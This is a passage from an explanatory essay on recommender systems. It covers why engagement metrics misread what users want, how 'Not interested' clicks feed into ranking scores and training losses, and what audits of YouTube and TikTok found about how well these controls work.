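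Showing raters up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, didn't solve this either. On a test about detecting dishonest AI systems, when the model's favourite answer was wrong and another answer shown was right, raters who picked one of the answers shown chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. The comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters weren't randomised, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A company that uses such assistance could have some raters judge the same items without it, and check whether they catch mistakes that the assisted raters miss.

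## What users know about their preferences that a recommender cannot infer

A user who steers a feed is judging her own preferences, unlike a doctor or a code reviewer. The recommender may have years of her viewing history, but the same behaviour can have different causes. Someone may watch a video of a plane crash to the end because she is interested in aviation, or because she couldn't look away. She knows which it was and whether she wants to see more videos like it.

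### An impulsive and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the recommender to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping that someone will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

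In their model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and when she has seen enough. The impulsive self goes straight on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, so the reflective self can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive one. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants to watch.
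- *W* is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she still wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The expected results of a visit are then:

items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

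The first term in each line covers the items she wanted. The second covers the overrun, when each item gives her nothing and lowers her net value by *W*. If her net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows four feeds with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hooks her | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
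| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

A platform that tests the second feed against the first sees visits grow from two items to five, and would probably keep the change even though it cuts the value to the user by three quarters. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish to lengthen visits, they reach six items and their value to her falls to zero. If it goes any further, she quits, so engagement rises steadily and then collapses. Visits to the fourth feed also last five items, so the platform can't distinguish it from the second by visit length, even though those visits are worth ten times as much to her.

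The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but fails because it misinterprets its evidence. A commercial interest in longer visits could make matters worse. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse, for instance if a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. But engagement is a good guide when no item strongly tempts users to keep going and all items are about equally valuable.

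The user could clear up the confusion by saying how many items she wanted to watch. If she wanted two and the platform knows she watched five, the overrun is three, which means that *p* is 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking about unwanted time in this way, but they warn against just minimising it, since someone who never opens the app has none. A platform could also insert a suggested break and see how many people leave at once. If many did, that would suggest that the impulsive self had been keeping them there.

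The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's true preferences, and it leaves out habits that build up over time. But a nurse who lets videos run for an hour after a night shift may be happy with that hour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which uses a similar model, lets a person's intentions differ between sessions. In that paper's model, the impulsive self determines only how long someone stays with an item after choosing to engage with it. If that is right, choosing an item is better evidence of what a person wants than the time they spend on it.

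### What Twitter users said about their tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working platform. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. They also described the emotions in it and, if it was political, its leaning and any hostility towards the author's political opponents.

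The table compares the engagement ranking with the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

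Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, so the study doesn't show that they would be better off with a newest-first feed. The ranking did worse only on politics, where it favoured angrier tweets that users were less keen to see. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, but that finding didn't reveal this problem.

Milli and colleagues then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and it was less partisan and less hostile. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed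 therefore risked showing people fewer opposing views.

This may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those that weren't hostile, instead of at random, readers saw much less hostility without seeing more from their own side. The researchers also cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues that found the opposite pattern for race and religion. There, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion.

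The analysis of the third feed was exploratory, and nobody used that feed in daily life. It was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so few civil tweets from the other side may have been available to include. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### What platforms have learned from other signals

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. The participants agreed that, compared with a chronological feed, ranking by predicted engagement increases *retention*, meaning how often people choose to come back. In experiments in 2020, people with a mostly chronological feed spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on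 Instagram over three months.

Some kinds of engagement are more informative than others. Participants thought that actions that took effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were better signs that someone would keep using a platform. When YouTube began counting watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention later rose.

Many platforms also score the quality of items, for example by using paid raters or a classifier to identify clickbait. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, whose activity was slightly higher after a month but lower after two years. Platforms typically test a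 change for one or two weeks before launching it, so they would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

These results support the argument, made in Lawfare by authors with experience of large platforms, that a company concerned with its platform's long-term health has reason to look beyond engagement. But a quality score is the same for every viewer, so it can't show what a particular person wants.

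A platform can ask a random sample of users whether a particular post was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop already used such surveys, though a Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary describes using them for recommendations as far from pervasive. One platform said the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers was typically about 0.2, which accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in the answers (0.2 squared). Some of the rest is surely noise, because survey answers depend on the wording and people tend to give nearly everything four or five out of five. Even so, such a model fails to predict most of what users would say if asked.

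It is less clear whether using surveys brings people back. Several platforms told the workshop that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, but predictions from other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues say surveys can increase retention, but they know of no clear public evidence that they do. The evidence that surveys change what people see is better. In a 15-day test, Facebook used predicted answers to "worth your time" in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

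Negative feedback can help too, even though few people give it. Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts, among other signals, to predict which posts people would dislike. Ranking with these predictions raised Facebook's "worth your time" measure by 3.3 percent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. Researchers don't know whether such changes make people happier in general. Experiments with ranking rarely produce a detectable change in well-being, and they don't capture effects that spread through a whole society.

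### Learning from return visits

If the impulsive self controls how long people stay, their decision to come back may say more about what they value. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the two selves by the timing of visits. They assume that every session makes another visit more likely, and that the effect of moreish content fades faster than the effect of useful content:

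rate of visits = *μ* + sum over past sessions of [ *α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*) ]

Here *μ* is the person's usual rate of visits and *s* is the time since each session. A session triggers *α*₁ extra visits through its moreishness and *α*₂ through its usefulness, and these effects fade at rates *β*₁ and *β*₂.

Suppose a purely moreish session and a purely useful one each trigger 0.4 extra visits on average, but the moreish session's effect fades at a rate of 2 per day and the useful session's at 0.1 per day. About 86 percent of the moreish session's extra visits then come within a day, compared with 10 percent of the useful session's. After a week, the moreish session has almost no effect left, while half of the useful session's extra visits are still to come. With enough data on visits, a recommender could therefore infer which content a person finds useful and show more of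 it.

The researchers prove that this separation is possible under fairly mild conditions if people behave as the model assumes. But they tested it only on simulated users, and the model leaves out long-term addiction, so someone who opens an app every morning out of compulsion would look like a satisfied user.

Return visits are also hard to learn from. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that they are infrequent, come late and are only partly due to any one recommendation. About 4 percent of people who had rarely used the service it studied moved to sustained higher use. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content predicted this change, while several shallower signals predicted the opposite after the researchers controlled for how much people had seen. Pinterest, a site where users save images and ideas, has tested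 a ranking system that also predicts whether people will return to what they save. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that most of these returns came within a few days, but that people tended to return later to home decor and event planning than to electronics or finance. A short delay may therefore reflect the topic rather than an impulse.

### Why stated preferences can mislead

Behaviour is still valuable evidence. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than lists of bestsellers did, though some gained much more than others. People put only a small part of their preferences into words, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *CTRL-Rec*, a paper on steering recommenders with written requests. A recommender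 therefore has to infer the rest from what people do.

The preferences people state may be aspirational. Someone can sincerely ask for history lectures and still prefer a comedy after work. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that, for young American adults, ranking by stated preferences was a promising complement to ranking by engagement. But the study's participants designed feeds for imagined people, and they may have chosen worthier news for them than they would read themselves.

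Requests can also be too vague to use. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 percent of people who were interviewed about their preferences preferred the resulting feed, and 29 percent preferred the baseline. Among those who filled in a structured form instead, 33 percent preferred the resulting feed and 28 percent preferred the baseline. The interview may have drawn out preferences that the form missed.

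Even a precise request goes out of date. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that monitors people's scrolling for signs of a new preference, suggests adding it to their list of preferences, and reminds them of changes to the list. This keeps the list current, but the system infers its suggestions from behaviour, so users have to reject the wrong ones.

Some engineers who build recommenders doubt that anyone can measure how far a feed departs from what people want. If a video service follows its subscribers' stated preferences and more of them cancel, the subscribers may have been wrong about what they wanted, or they may have wanted to watch less television. Asking people whether they are satisfied may not show which explanation is right because, as Stray and colleagues note, even placebo controls, which don't change the feed, can make users more satisfied.

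This is a good reason to distrust any single score for a whole feed. Narrower questions, such as whether someone wants more tweets like this one or how many videos she meant to watch, are easier to answer. The video service could offer the new ranking to a random half of its subscribers and, some months later, ask the people who left from each half whether they were glad they left.

### What a feedback control can convey

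Users have at least four kinds of knowledge that their behaviour may hide.

| What the user knows | What the recommender may see | What it would need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Her interest has changed, because the wedding was last Saturday | Months of clicks on wedding dresses | The topic is finished |
| Baby videos distress her, because she has lost a pregnancy | Long views of baby videos | Stop showing them now, even if she watches |
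| She regrets the hour she spent on celebrity gossip | An unusually long session | Show less of it, although she would watch more |
| She watched a conspiracy video to prepare a lesson | One complete viewing | Ignore this viewing |

Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, the wedding is a fact the algorithm lacks. But the recommender would eventually infer her preference from her skipping the dresses, so clicking "show fewer like this" mainly saves time. Waiting doesn't help when content distresses her or she regrets watching it, because she may keep watching, and the recommender treats each viewing as a reason to show her more. A control can help in these cases only if the recommender gives it more weight than an accurate prediction that she will watch.

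A user who clicks "Not interested" may be bored or distressed, and the click doesn't show which. Likes are ambiguous too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, and who may care about the awards, the artist or the dress. To learn the reason, the platform has to ask a further question or let the user explain in words.

Users find it hard to report regret at the time, because they would have to stop and click while still acting on impulse. They might find it easier the next morning, if the app asked them about the night before.

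## How a "show fewer like this" click changes recommendations

When someone clicks "Not interested" or "show fewer like this", the platform learns only that this person rejected this item at this moment. It can easily hide that item. To change other recommendations, it must guess which items are similar, make them less likely to appear, and keep a lasting record. Each of these steps can fail to reflect what the person meant.

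### What "like this" refers to

For *Why Social Media Users Press "Not Interested"*, Hong (2025) interviewed 28 people who had each used Instagram's "Not interested" button more than 12 times in the past year. Instagram keeps a history of these clicks, so participants could look back at the posts and explain what had bothered them. The table gives five of their cases. The wrong guesses in the last column are invented, but each would fit the behaviour Instagram could observe.

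| What the participant clicked on | What they wanted less of | A plausible wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| A dancer with a powerful style | That dancer, not dance | All dance videos |
| Posts about the personality type ISTP | Reminders of an ex-girlfriend | All posts about personality |
| Dance challenges | The repetition | The music in the videos |
| Posts that were interesting in themselves | Hateful comments underneath | The subject of the posts |
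| Craft videos | Time they regretted afterwards | Nothing, because they had watched to the end |

Other participants had clicked the button on posts that would embarrass them if a friend saw the screen, or that were just mediocre. Hong recruited people who use the button often, many of them through Korean university communities, so the mix of reasons may differ among other users.

*Not interested* was also the most common kind of explicit feedback in another user study, *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), where 21 participants reported using it. They clicked it on a single post to avoid seeing similar content in future. Only three had used a setting for choosing whole topics. Most people therefore leave the software to work out which other posts a click should affect.

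The software often does this with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to items so that similar items get similar numbers. Two videos can get similar numbers because they share a maker, subject, look or audience, and the similarity doesn't show which. One of Hong's participants found that clicking got rid of photographs of college acceptance certificates, which all look alike. Another, who follows baseball, kept getting cheerleaders from baseball games. We would expect both outcomes if Instagram relies on embeddings, though the participants could only guess at its method.

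### One click in the ranking score

Suppose a recommender ranks videos by this invented formula:

score = P(watch) + 0.5 × P(like) − *w* × P(not interested)

A user whose wedding is over clicks "Not interested" on a video about wedding dresses. She has a 0.6 probability of watching another wedding-dress video and a 0.1 probability of liking it. Her click raises the predicted probability that she will click "Not interested" on this second video from 0.01 to 0.10. A competing video about cooking scores 0.40.

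| Weight *w* | Wedding video before the click | Wedding video after the click | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

With a weight of 4, the wedding video drops below the cooking video. With a weight of 1, it stays above, and she sees no change in the order. The click improved the prediction equally in both cases, so what she sees depends on the weight the designers chose. In this example, the order changes only if the weight is more than 2.5.

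Real weights can be much larger. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article in Russian, describes the weights that X published for its "For You" feed on August 13, 2026. A like has a weight of 0.5 and "Not interested" a weight of −43.2. If the predicted probability of "Not interested" rises by one percentage point, a post's score falls by 0.43 points, as much as if the predicted probability of a like fell by 86 percentage points.

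To score a post, X multiplies the weight for each action by the probability that this particular viewer will take it, not by the number of people who have taken it. The weight for reporting a post is −234, which some readers took to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. "Not interested" needs a large weight for the same reason.

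A click may also take time to affect the feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of X's code, the system can store up to 750 scored posts for 180 seconds and reuse them when the user refreshes. Someone who refreshes right after clicking may see much the same posts and decide that the button doesn't work.

The effect of a click can fade. In the invented example with a weight of 4, the wedding video stays below the cooking video only while the predicted probability that she clicks "Not interested" on it is above 0.0625. If the rise caused by her earlier click halves every week, the wedding video ranks above the cooking video again after about five and a half days. The click can also drop out of the history the model uses. If that history is her last 500 items and she watches 100 a day, this happens after five days.

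### Filters, score terms and training labels

A negative term in the score is one of three common ways to use a click, and a platform can combine them.

| Use of the click | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | The system removes every item that matches a rule, such as one from a blocked account | A rule that is too wide removes things the person wants, and one that is too narrow misses near copies |
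| Negative term in the score | Similar items lose points, but a high enough predicted interest can still outweigh the loss | The effect depends on the weight and on what else is available |
| Training label | The model learns to pick fewer such items, for this person and for others who behave similarly | One click has little influence on a model that learns from very many people |

X filters posts as well as scoring them. Before ranking, it removes posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. The filter keeps a blocked account out whatever its score, so blocking is not a weaker control than "Not interested", even though it has a smaller negative weight in the score (−31.2 against −43.2).

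Filters work well when a person is certain and can name what she wants removed. "Like this" is harder to filter because someone first has to turn it into a rule. *CoNRec* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, reports that many platforms block the whole category of a rejected item, which often removes too much. In its example, a shopper dislikes bulky footwear and wired audio equipment. Blocking all footwear and audio equipment would also remove the slim shoes and wireless headphones she might buy.

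A penalty term in the score avoids this, since an item the person is very likely to enjoy can still be recommended. But it is unsuitable when someone needs a topic to stop, as with baby videos after a lost pregnancy, because high predicted interest may outweigh the penalty.

Users may not expect a click used as a training label to affect other people's recommendations, but it can, because the resulting model serves everyone. Hong's participants generally valued "Not interested" because they thought it changed only their own feed and didn't harm the creator or spoil the post for others. On X, according to comments in the code that Antipov reports, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. That limits the harm a group can do by rejecting someone's posts together, but each click can still change what other people see.

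### Teaching a model what not to recommend

Recommenders used to learn mostly from what people watched or liked. Candidate generation, the first rough cut, often had no training goal for rejected items and left them to later steps. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, added such a goal to a short-form content platform with billions of users. Their model gives each item a probability of being the right one to recommend:

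*p*(*y*|**s**) = exp(**s** · **v**ᵧ) / sum over all items *y*′ of exp(**s** · **v**ᵧ′)

Here *y* is the item, **s** is a list of numbers that summarises the user's history, and **v**ᵧ is a list that describes the item. The product **s** · **v**ᵧ is large when the two match well. Dividing by the sum over the whole catalogue makes the probabilities add up to one. Training then minimises this loss:

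loss = −Σ(positive) *rᵢ* log *p*(*yᵢ*|**s***ᵢ*) − Σ(negative) *wᵢ* log(1 − *p*(*yᵢ*|**s***ᵢ*))

The first sum covers past cases *i* in which a user responded well to an item, each weighted by *rᵢ*, and it shrinks as the model gives those items higher probabilities. The second sum, the "not-to-recommend" loss, covers items that users disliked or skipped, each weighted by *wᵢ*, and it shrinks as the model gives those items lower probabilities. For example, a disliked item with a weight of 1 adds 0.22 to the loss if its probability is 20 percent, but 0.02 if its probability is 2 percent.

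Keeping the ordinary loss and giving rejected items a negative weight would be simpler, but rejected items that the model already almost never picks could then dominate the training. This is because log *p* falls without limit as *p* approaches zero, and its slope is 1/*p*, which is a million for an item with a probability of one in a million. The slope of the not-to-recommend term is 1/(1 − *p*), which is almost exactly 1 for the same item.

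Wang and colleagues tried several versions on real users of the platform's homepage. They also ran 2,000 simulations to measure how the model responds to a single dislike. Each simulated user consumed 49 recommended items and then watched a fiftieth for a long time. In one branch the user stopped there, and in the other the user also disliked the item. They compared how many of the next recommendations in each branch came from the same content cluster or the same creator as that item.

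| What the candidate model does with dislikes | Live change in the dislike rate | Fewer similar candidates after one dislike (by content, by creator) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Baseline | No reduction |
| Reads them as part of the user's history | −0.34% (not significant) | 22.7%, 22.8% |
| Reads them and trains on them | −2.44% | 60.8%, 64.1% |

Leaving disliked items out of the history lowered the live dislike rate by 0.84 percent. With the new loss, repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60 percent.

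The live effects are much smaller than the simulated ones, partly because the live platform already handled dislikes in other ways at the ranking stage. The live dislike rate also includes users who had never disliked anything, while the simulation covers only the moment after a dislike. The simulation is also limited to what the candidate model supplies next, not what people finally see or what happens a week later.

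The method didn't seem to take away things users wanted. In the platform's full-screen feed, a model-based measure of satisfying consumption stayed level while unsatisfying consumption fell by 0.35 percent. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained on skips, which are much more common than dislikes. Their measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.40 percent, and the number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61 percent. The increase in people active for that long is less clearly a benefit, since people regret some long sessions.

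### Predicting dislikes directly

Newer methods are designed to predict dislikes directly. Chen and colleagues use a language model to generate a list of products that a particular shopper on Taobao, one of Alibaba's shopping sites, is likely to reject. The system then compares each product the ranker proposes with that list and removes it if its similarity to the closest match exceeds a threshold. Because the filter is learned, it can in principle remove bulky slippers but keep slim ones for someone who has rejected bulky shoes.

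Once the platform stops showing a shopper bulky shoes, she can't reject them again, so the platform gets less evidence of her dislike. On Taobao, the next product a person rejected belonged to their most disliked category only 7 percent of the time, and to one of their four most disliked categories 17 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore train and test their model on everything a person rejects over the following seven days, which covers 48 percent of those four categories. They report better results than earlier methods on Taobao's data, though testing on a dataset can't show whether shoppers notice the difference.

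### Why the topic comes back

People give few negative signals compared with everything else they do. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined data on 27,000 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, who had watched about 32 million videos between them. Only about 29 percent had given negative feedback on even one video. On Taobao, a person's history of items clicked on, saved or bought is generally at least five times as long as their history of rejected items. When Chen and colleagues gave an existing model both histories instead of the rejections alone, its success at predicting dislikes fell by 45 percent. The model gave most weight to the longer history. Their own method starts with three days of rejections, then adds older ones, and finally the positive history.

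Watching a video before rejecting it can also weaken the effect of the click. One of Hong's participants could reject gossip posts on sight because of their typical cover image, but had to watch gossip videos to the end before deciding whether to reject them. The participant suspected that this made the click less effective. In the wedding example, if a full viewing raises P(watch) for similar videos from 0.6 to 0.8, the score after a click with a weight of 4 is 0.45 instead of 0.25, and the wedding video stays above the cooking video. Some participants avoided opening posts they disliked and clicked "Not interested" from the overview page.

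In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, users watched the item for a long time before they disliked it. The number of similar candidates still dropped sharply, so a dislike can have a large effect even after a long viewing, if the model trains on dislikes. But the simulation compared these users with users who watched the item and didn't dislike it, so it doesn't establish that the click cancels the viewing completely. Testing that would need a third branch in which the user never saw the item.

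Similar videos can also keep appearing because there are so many of them. Suppose the candidate list has 300 videos, 100 of them about weddings. A reduction of 60.8 percent leaves about 39, enough to fill a ten-video screen several times over if the ranker scores them highly. Several of Hong's participants blamed the number of similar posts from other users, such as the many versions of one dance challenge. Putting a strong penalty in the ranker instead has a different limit, because the ranker can't fill the screen with cooking videos if the candidate list contains hardly any. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that on X, posts whose predicted negatives outweigh their positives get scores in a narrow band just above zero. They rank below all other posts but keep their order relative to one another, so they may still appear.

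The effect of these clicks can fade when the user stops making them. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that an unwanted topic again dominated the feeds of many of their TikTok test accounts once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest.

### Designing the click

The most useful addition is a way for people to say why they clicked, which some platforms already offer. Hong points out two drawbacks. Asking for a reason slows people down when they click partly to get away from a post quickly, and it can force them to face a dislike they would rather not spell out. The app could therefore hide the post first and then offer a few optional answers that fit it, such as "this dancer", "dance challenges" or "too many of these lately". The answer should change what the system does. If someone picks "too many of these lately", the system should limit how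 often the topic appears rather than infer that the person dislikes it.

If she gives no answer, a narrow guess is usually the safer default. She can click again if another unwanted post appears, but if the guess is too wide, she never sees the posts she would have liked and doesn't know to correct it. Distressing topics are an exception. Each unwanted post that gets through hurts, so a wide filter may be better even if it removes some harmless posts.

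The app should also show which scope it applied. A message such as "Fewer videos from this dancer" lets the user notice if the system got it wrong, which "Thanks for your feedback" doesn't. The message should also mention any delay. A week later, the app could add a count, such as three dance challenges this week compared with 12 in the week before her click. Hong's participants had no such information and made up theories, such as that five clicks would certainly be enough. One sometimes rejected post after post in the feed to "beat the algorithm".

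That effort suggests people want to express how strongly they feel. Hong proposes letting repeated presses signal stronger discomfort, or letting users set the strength themselves. In the ranking formula, a second press might double *w* for that topic. The platform could also stop counting a viewing as a sign of interest when it ends in "Not interested", so people wouldn't have to reject videos before watching them.

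Users need to be able to undo a click because their interests change, and so do the system's guesses about them. Hong warns against letting a click override all later signs of interest, since the topic would stay suppressed even after the user returned to it. Instagram's history of past clicks is a good start. A better version would show what each click affects, let the user narrow or cancel it, and ask her before it expires whether she still wants less of the topic. The person who clicked to see fewer reminders of an ex-girlfriend could then bring back the personality posts a year later without searching for them.

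Platforms can test much of this before launch by extending Wang and colleagues' simulation from one step to several weeks of simulated use. They could compare the feeds of two simulated users with identical histories, only one of whom clicks "show fewer like this", to see how widely the click changes recommendations and when the effect wears off. Adding a third user who rejects the same video without watching it would show how much watching the video first weakens the click's effect.

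## Tests of whether feedback controls work

Researchers outside the platforms can't run such simulations because they don't have the recommender, but they can reject videos on the live service and count how many similar ones still appear. Two audits of YouTube and one of TikTok did this and got very different results.

### Volunteers on YouTube

*Meager and inadequate*, a report by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, describes an experiment in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension between December 2021 and June 2022. The extension could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a "Dislike", a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the volunteer's watch history. In the fifth group, the button did nothing, which provided a baseline. The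 sixth group had no button.

Mozilla paired every rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. It counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the rest. Compared with the button that did nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent.

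Bad recommendations made up about 2.3 percent of the pairs in the baseline group. If the same reductions apply to that rate, then of the next 1,000 recommendations after a user rejects a video, about 23 would be similar to it when YouTube gets no signal, 20 after "Not interested" and 13 after "Don't recommend channel". The average participant received about 25,000 recommendations during the experiment, so even the lowest rate can mean hundreds of similar videos.

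Mozilla checked whether the "Don't recommend channel" button stops recommendations from the rejected video's channel. About 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from that channel in the baseline group, compared with about 0.1 percent with the button, so it usually worked but not always. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because people went back to the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains all of them.

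Mozilla's measure counts every video similar to a rejected one as unwanted. In one of its examples, a participant rejected a Fox News clip of the presenter Tucker Carlson and was later recommended another. That person may have been tired of Carlson, or may have objected only to the first clip. Mozilla accepts that one rejection may not justify removing a whole topic, and that what people watch afterwards may justify similar recommendations.

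### Automated accounts on YouTube

For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) ran a sock-puppet audit, using automated accounts whose behavior they set in advance. In August 2022, each of 140 accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics, then repeated one strategy 40 times. For example, accounts assigned to "Not interested" clicked it on a topic video whenever the homepage showed one. Control accounts only refreshed the page. Five accounts tried each strategy on each topic.

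The table shows how much of the homepage's top ten was on the topic before and after.

| Topic | "Not interested" | "Don't recommend channel" | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 18% to 0% | 28% to 10% | 20% to 22% |
| Antitheism | 42% to 2% | 44% to 22% | 32% to 38% |
| Political left | 28% to 10% | 30% to 16% | 20% to 34% |
| Political right | 26% to 2% | 36% to 24% | 32% to 42% |
| Average relative change | −88% | −49% | +32% |

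Each percentage is based on only 50 recommendations, ten from each of five accounts, so a single video is 2 percent. Still, "Not interested" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics. Deleting watched videos from the history reduced them by an average of 77 percent, compared with 38 percent for watching neutral news.

After an account used "Don't recommend channel", videos on the topic still appeared, but almost all came from channels the account hadn't rejected. "Not interested" also removed most videos from similar channels that the account had never clicked on.

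No strategy significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues always measured these beside a video on the unwanted topic, and they suggest that the video on screen affects them more than the account's earlier activity does. A user who opens another video on a topic she has rejected should therefore expect to see more videos on that topic beside it.

### Why the YouTube results differ

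"Not interested" was the least effective button in Mozilla's experiment and the most effective in the audit by Liu and colleagues, although the two studies took place within months of each other.

| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who clicked | Volunteers with their own viewing histories | New accounts trained on one topic |
| Number of clicks | About five per person who rejected anything, on any subject | Up to 40, all on one topic |
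| What counted as unwanted | Any later video similar to a rejected one | Topic videos in the top ten |
| Comparison | People whose button did nothing | The same accounts before they clicked |
| Time covered | Up to several months | A few hours |

The choice of comparison explains little of the difference in results. Across the four topics, an average of 3.5 percent of the homepage was still on the topic at the end for the "Not interested" accounts, compared with 34 percent for the accounts that took no action. Using the no-action accounts as the baseline makes the reduction 90 percent instead of 88. The time covered doesn't seem to explain much either, because Mozilla found that the buttons' effectiveness didn't change significantly over the weeks after a rejection.

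The number and focus of the clicks are a more likely explanation. Dozens of rejections on one topic show what the user objects to more clearly than five rejections on assorted subjects. A click on "Don't recommend channel" identifies the unwanted channel immediately, which could be why that button did best when people clicked only a few times. Mozilla's volunteers also kept using YouTube normally and may have watched more videos like those they had rejected, while the "Not interested" accounts watched nothing during their 40 rounds. Mozilla's overall figures also include recommendations beside playing videos, where it too found the buttons less effective.

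Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Researchers could do so by clicking a feedback control one, five, 20 or 40 times on matched accounts and comparing their feeds. Until then, the 88 percent figure is best read as what a persistent user might achieve on the homepage, and the 11 percent figure as closer to what people get from occasional clicks.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

In an audit of TikTok published in May 2026, Kaplan and colleagues found a way to compare accounts with the same history. They ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded what it reported to the company about each video an account watched or skipped. They then sent the same reports from new accounts, which TikTok treated as if they had watched those videos. To check the method, they cloned one account four times and looked at the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for each. The clones' feeds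 contained about as much cooking content as the original's, and far more than the feeds of accounts with no history.

Researchers can give several accounts identical histories by cloning, then use each one differently. Chance still affects which videos each account gets, but the accounts all start with the same interests.

A language model classified each video as on or off topic, using its description, its hashtags and the creator's profile. The model's labels matched those of human raters about 94 to 96 percent of the time. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the feeds probably contained more cooking than it counted.

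The first test used six clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. Each clone went through 200 more videos.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Accounts | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 2 | 30.5% (122 of 400) |
| Skipped them | 2 | 16% (64 of 400) |
| Clicked "Not Interested" | 2 | 4.75% (19 of 400) |

Skipping reduced cooking videos by about 48 percent compared with watching, and clicking reduced them by 84 percent. The feeds of the accounts that clicked no longer differed significantly from those of two accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The clicks had this effect even though the accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it.

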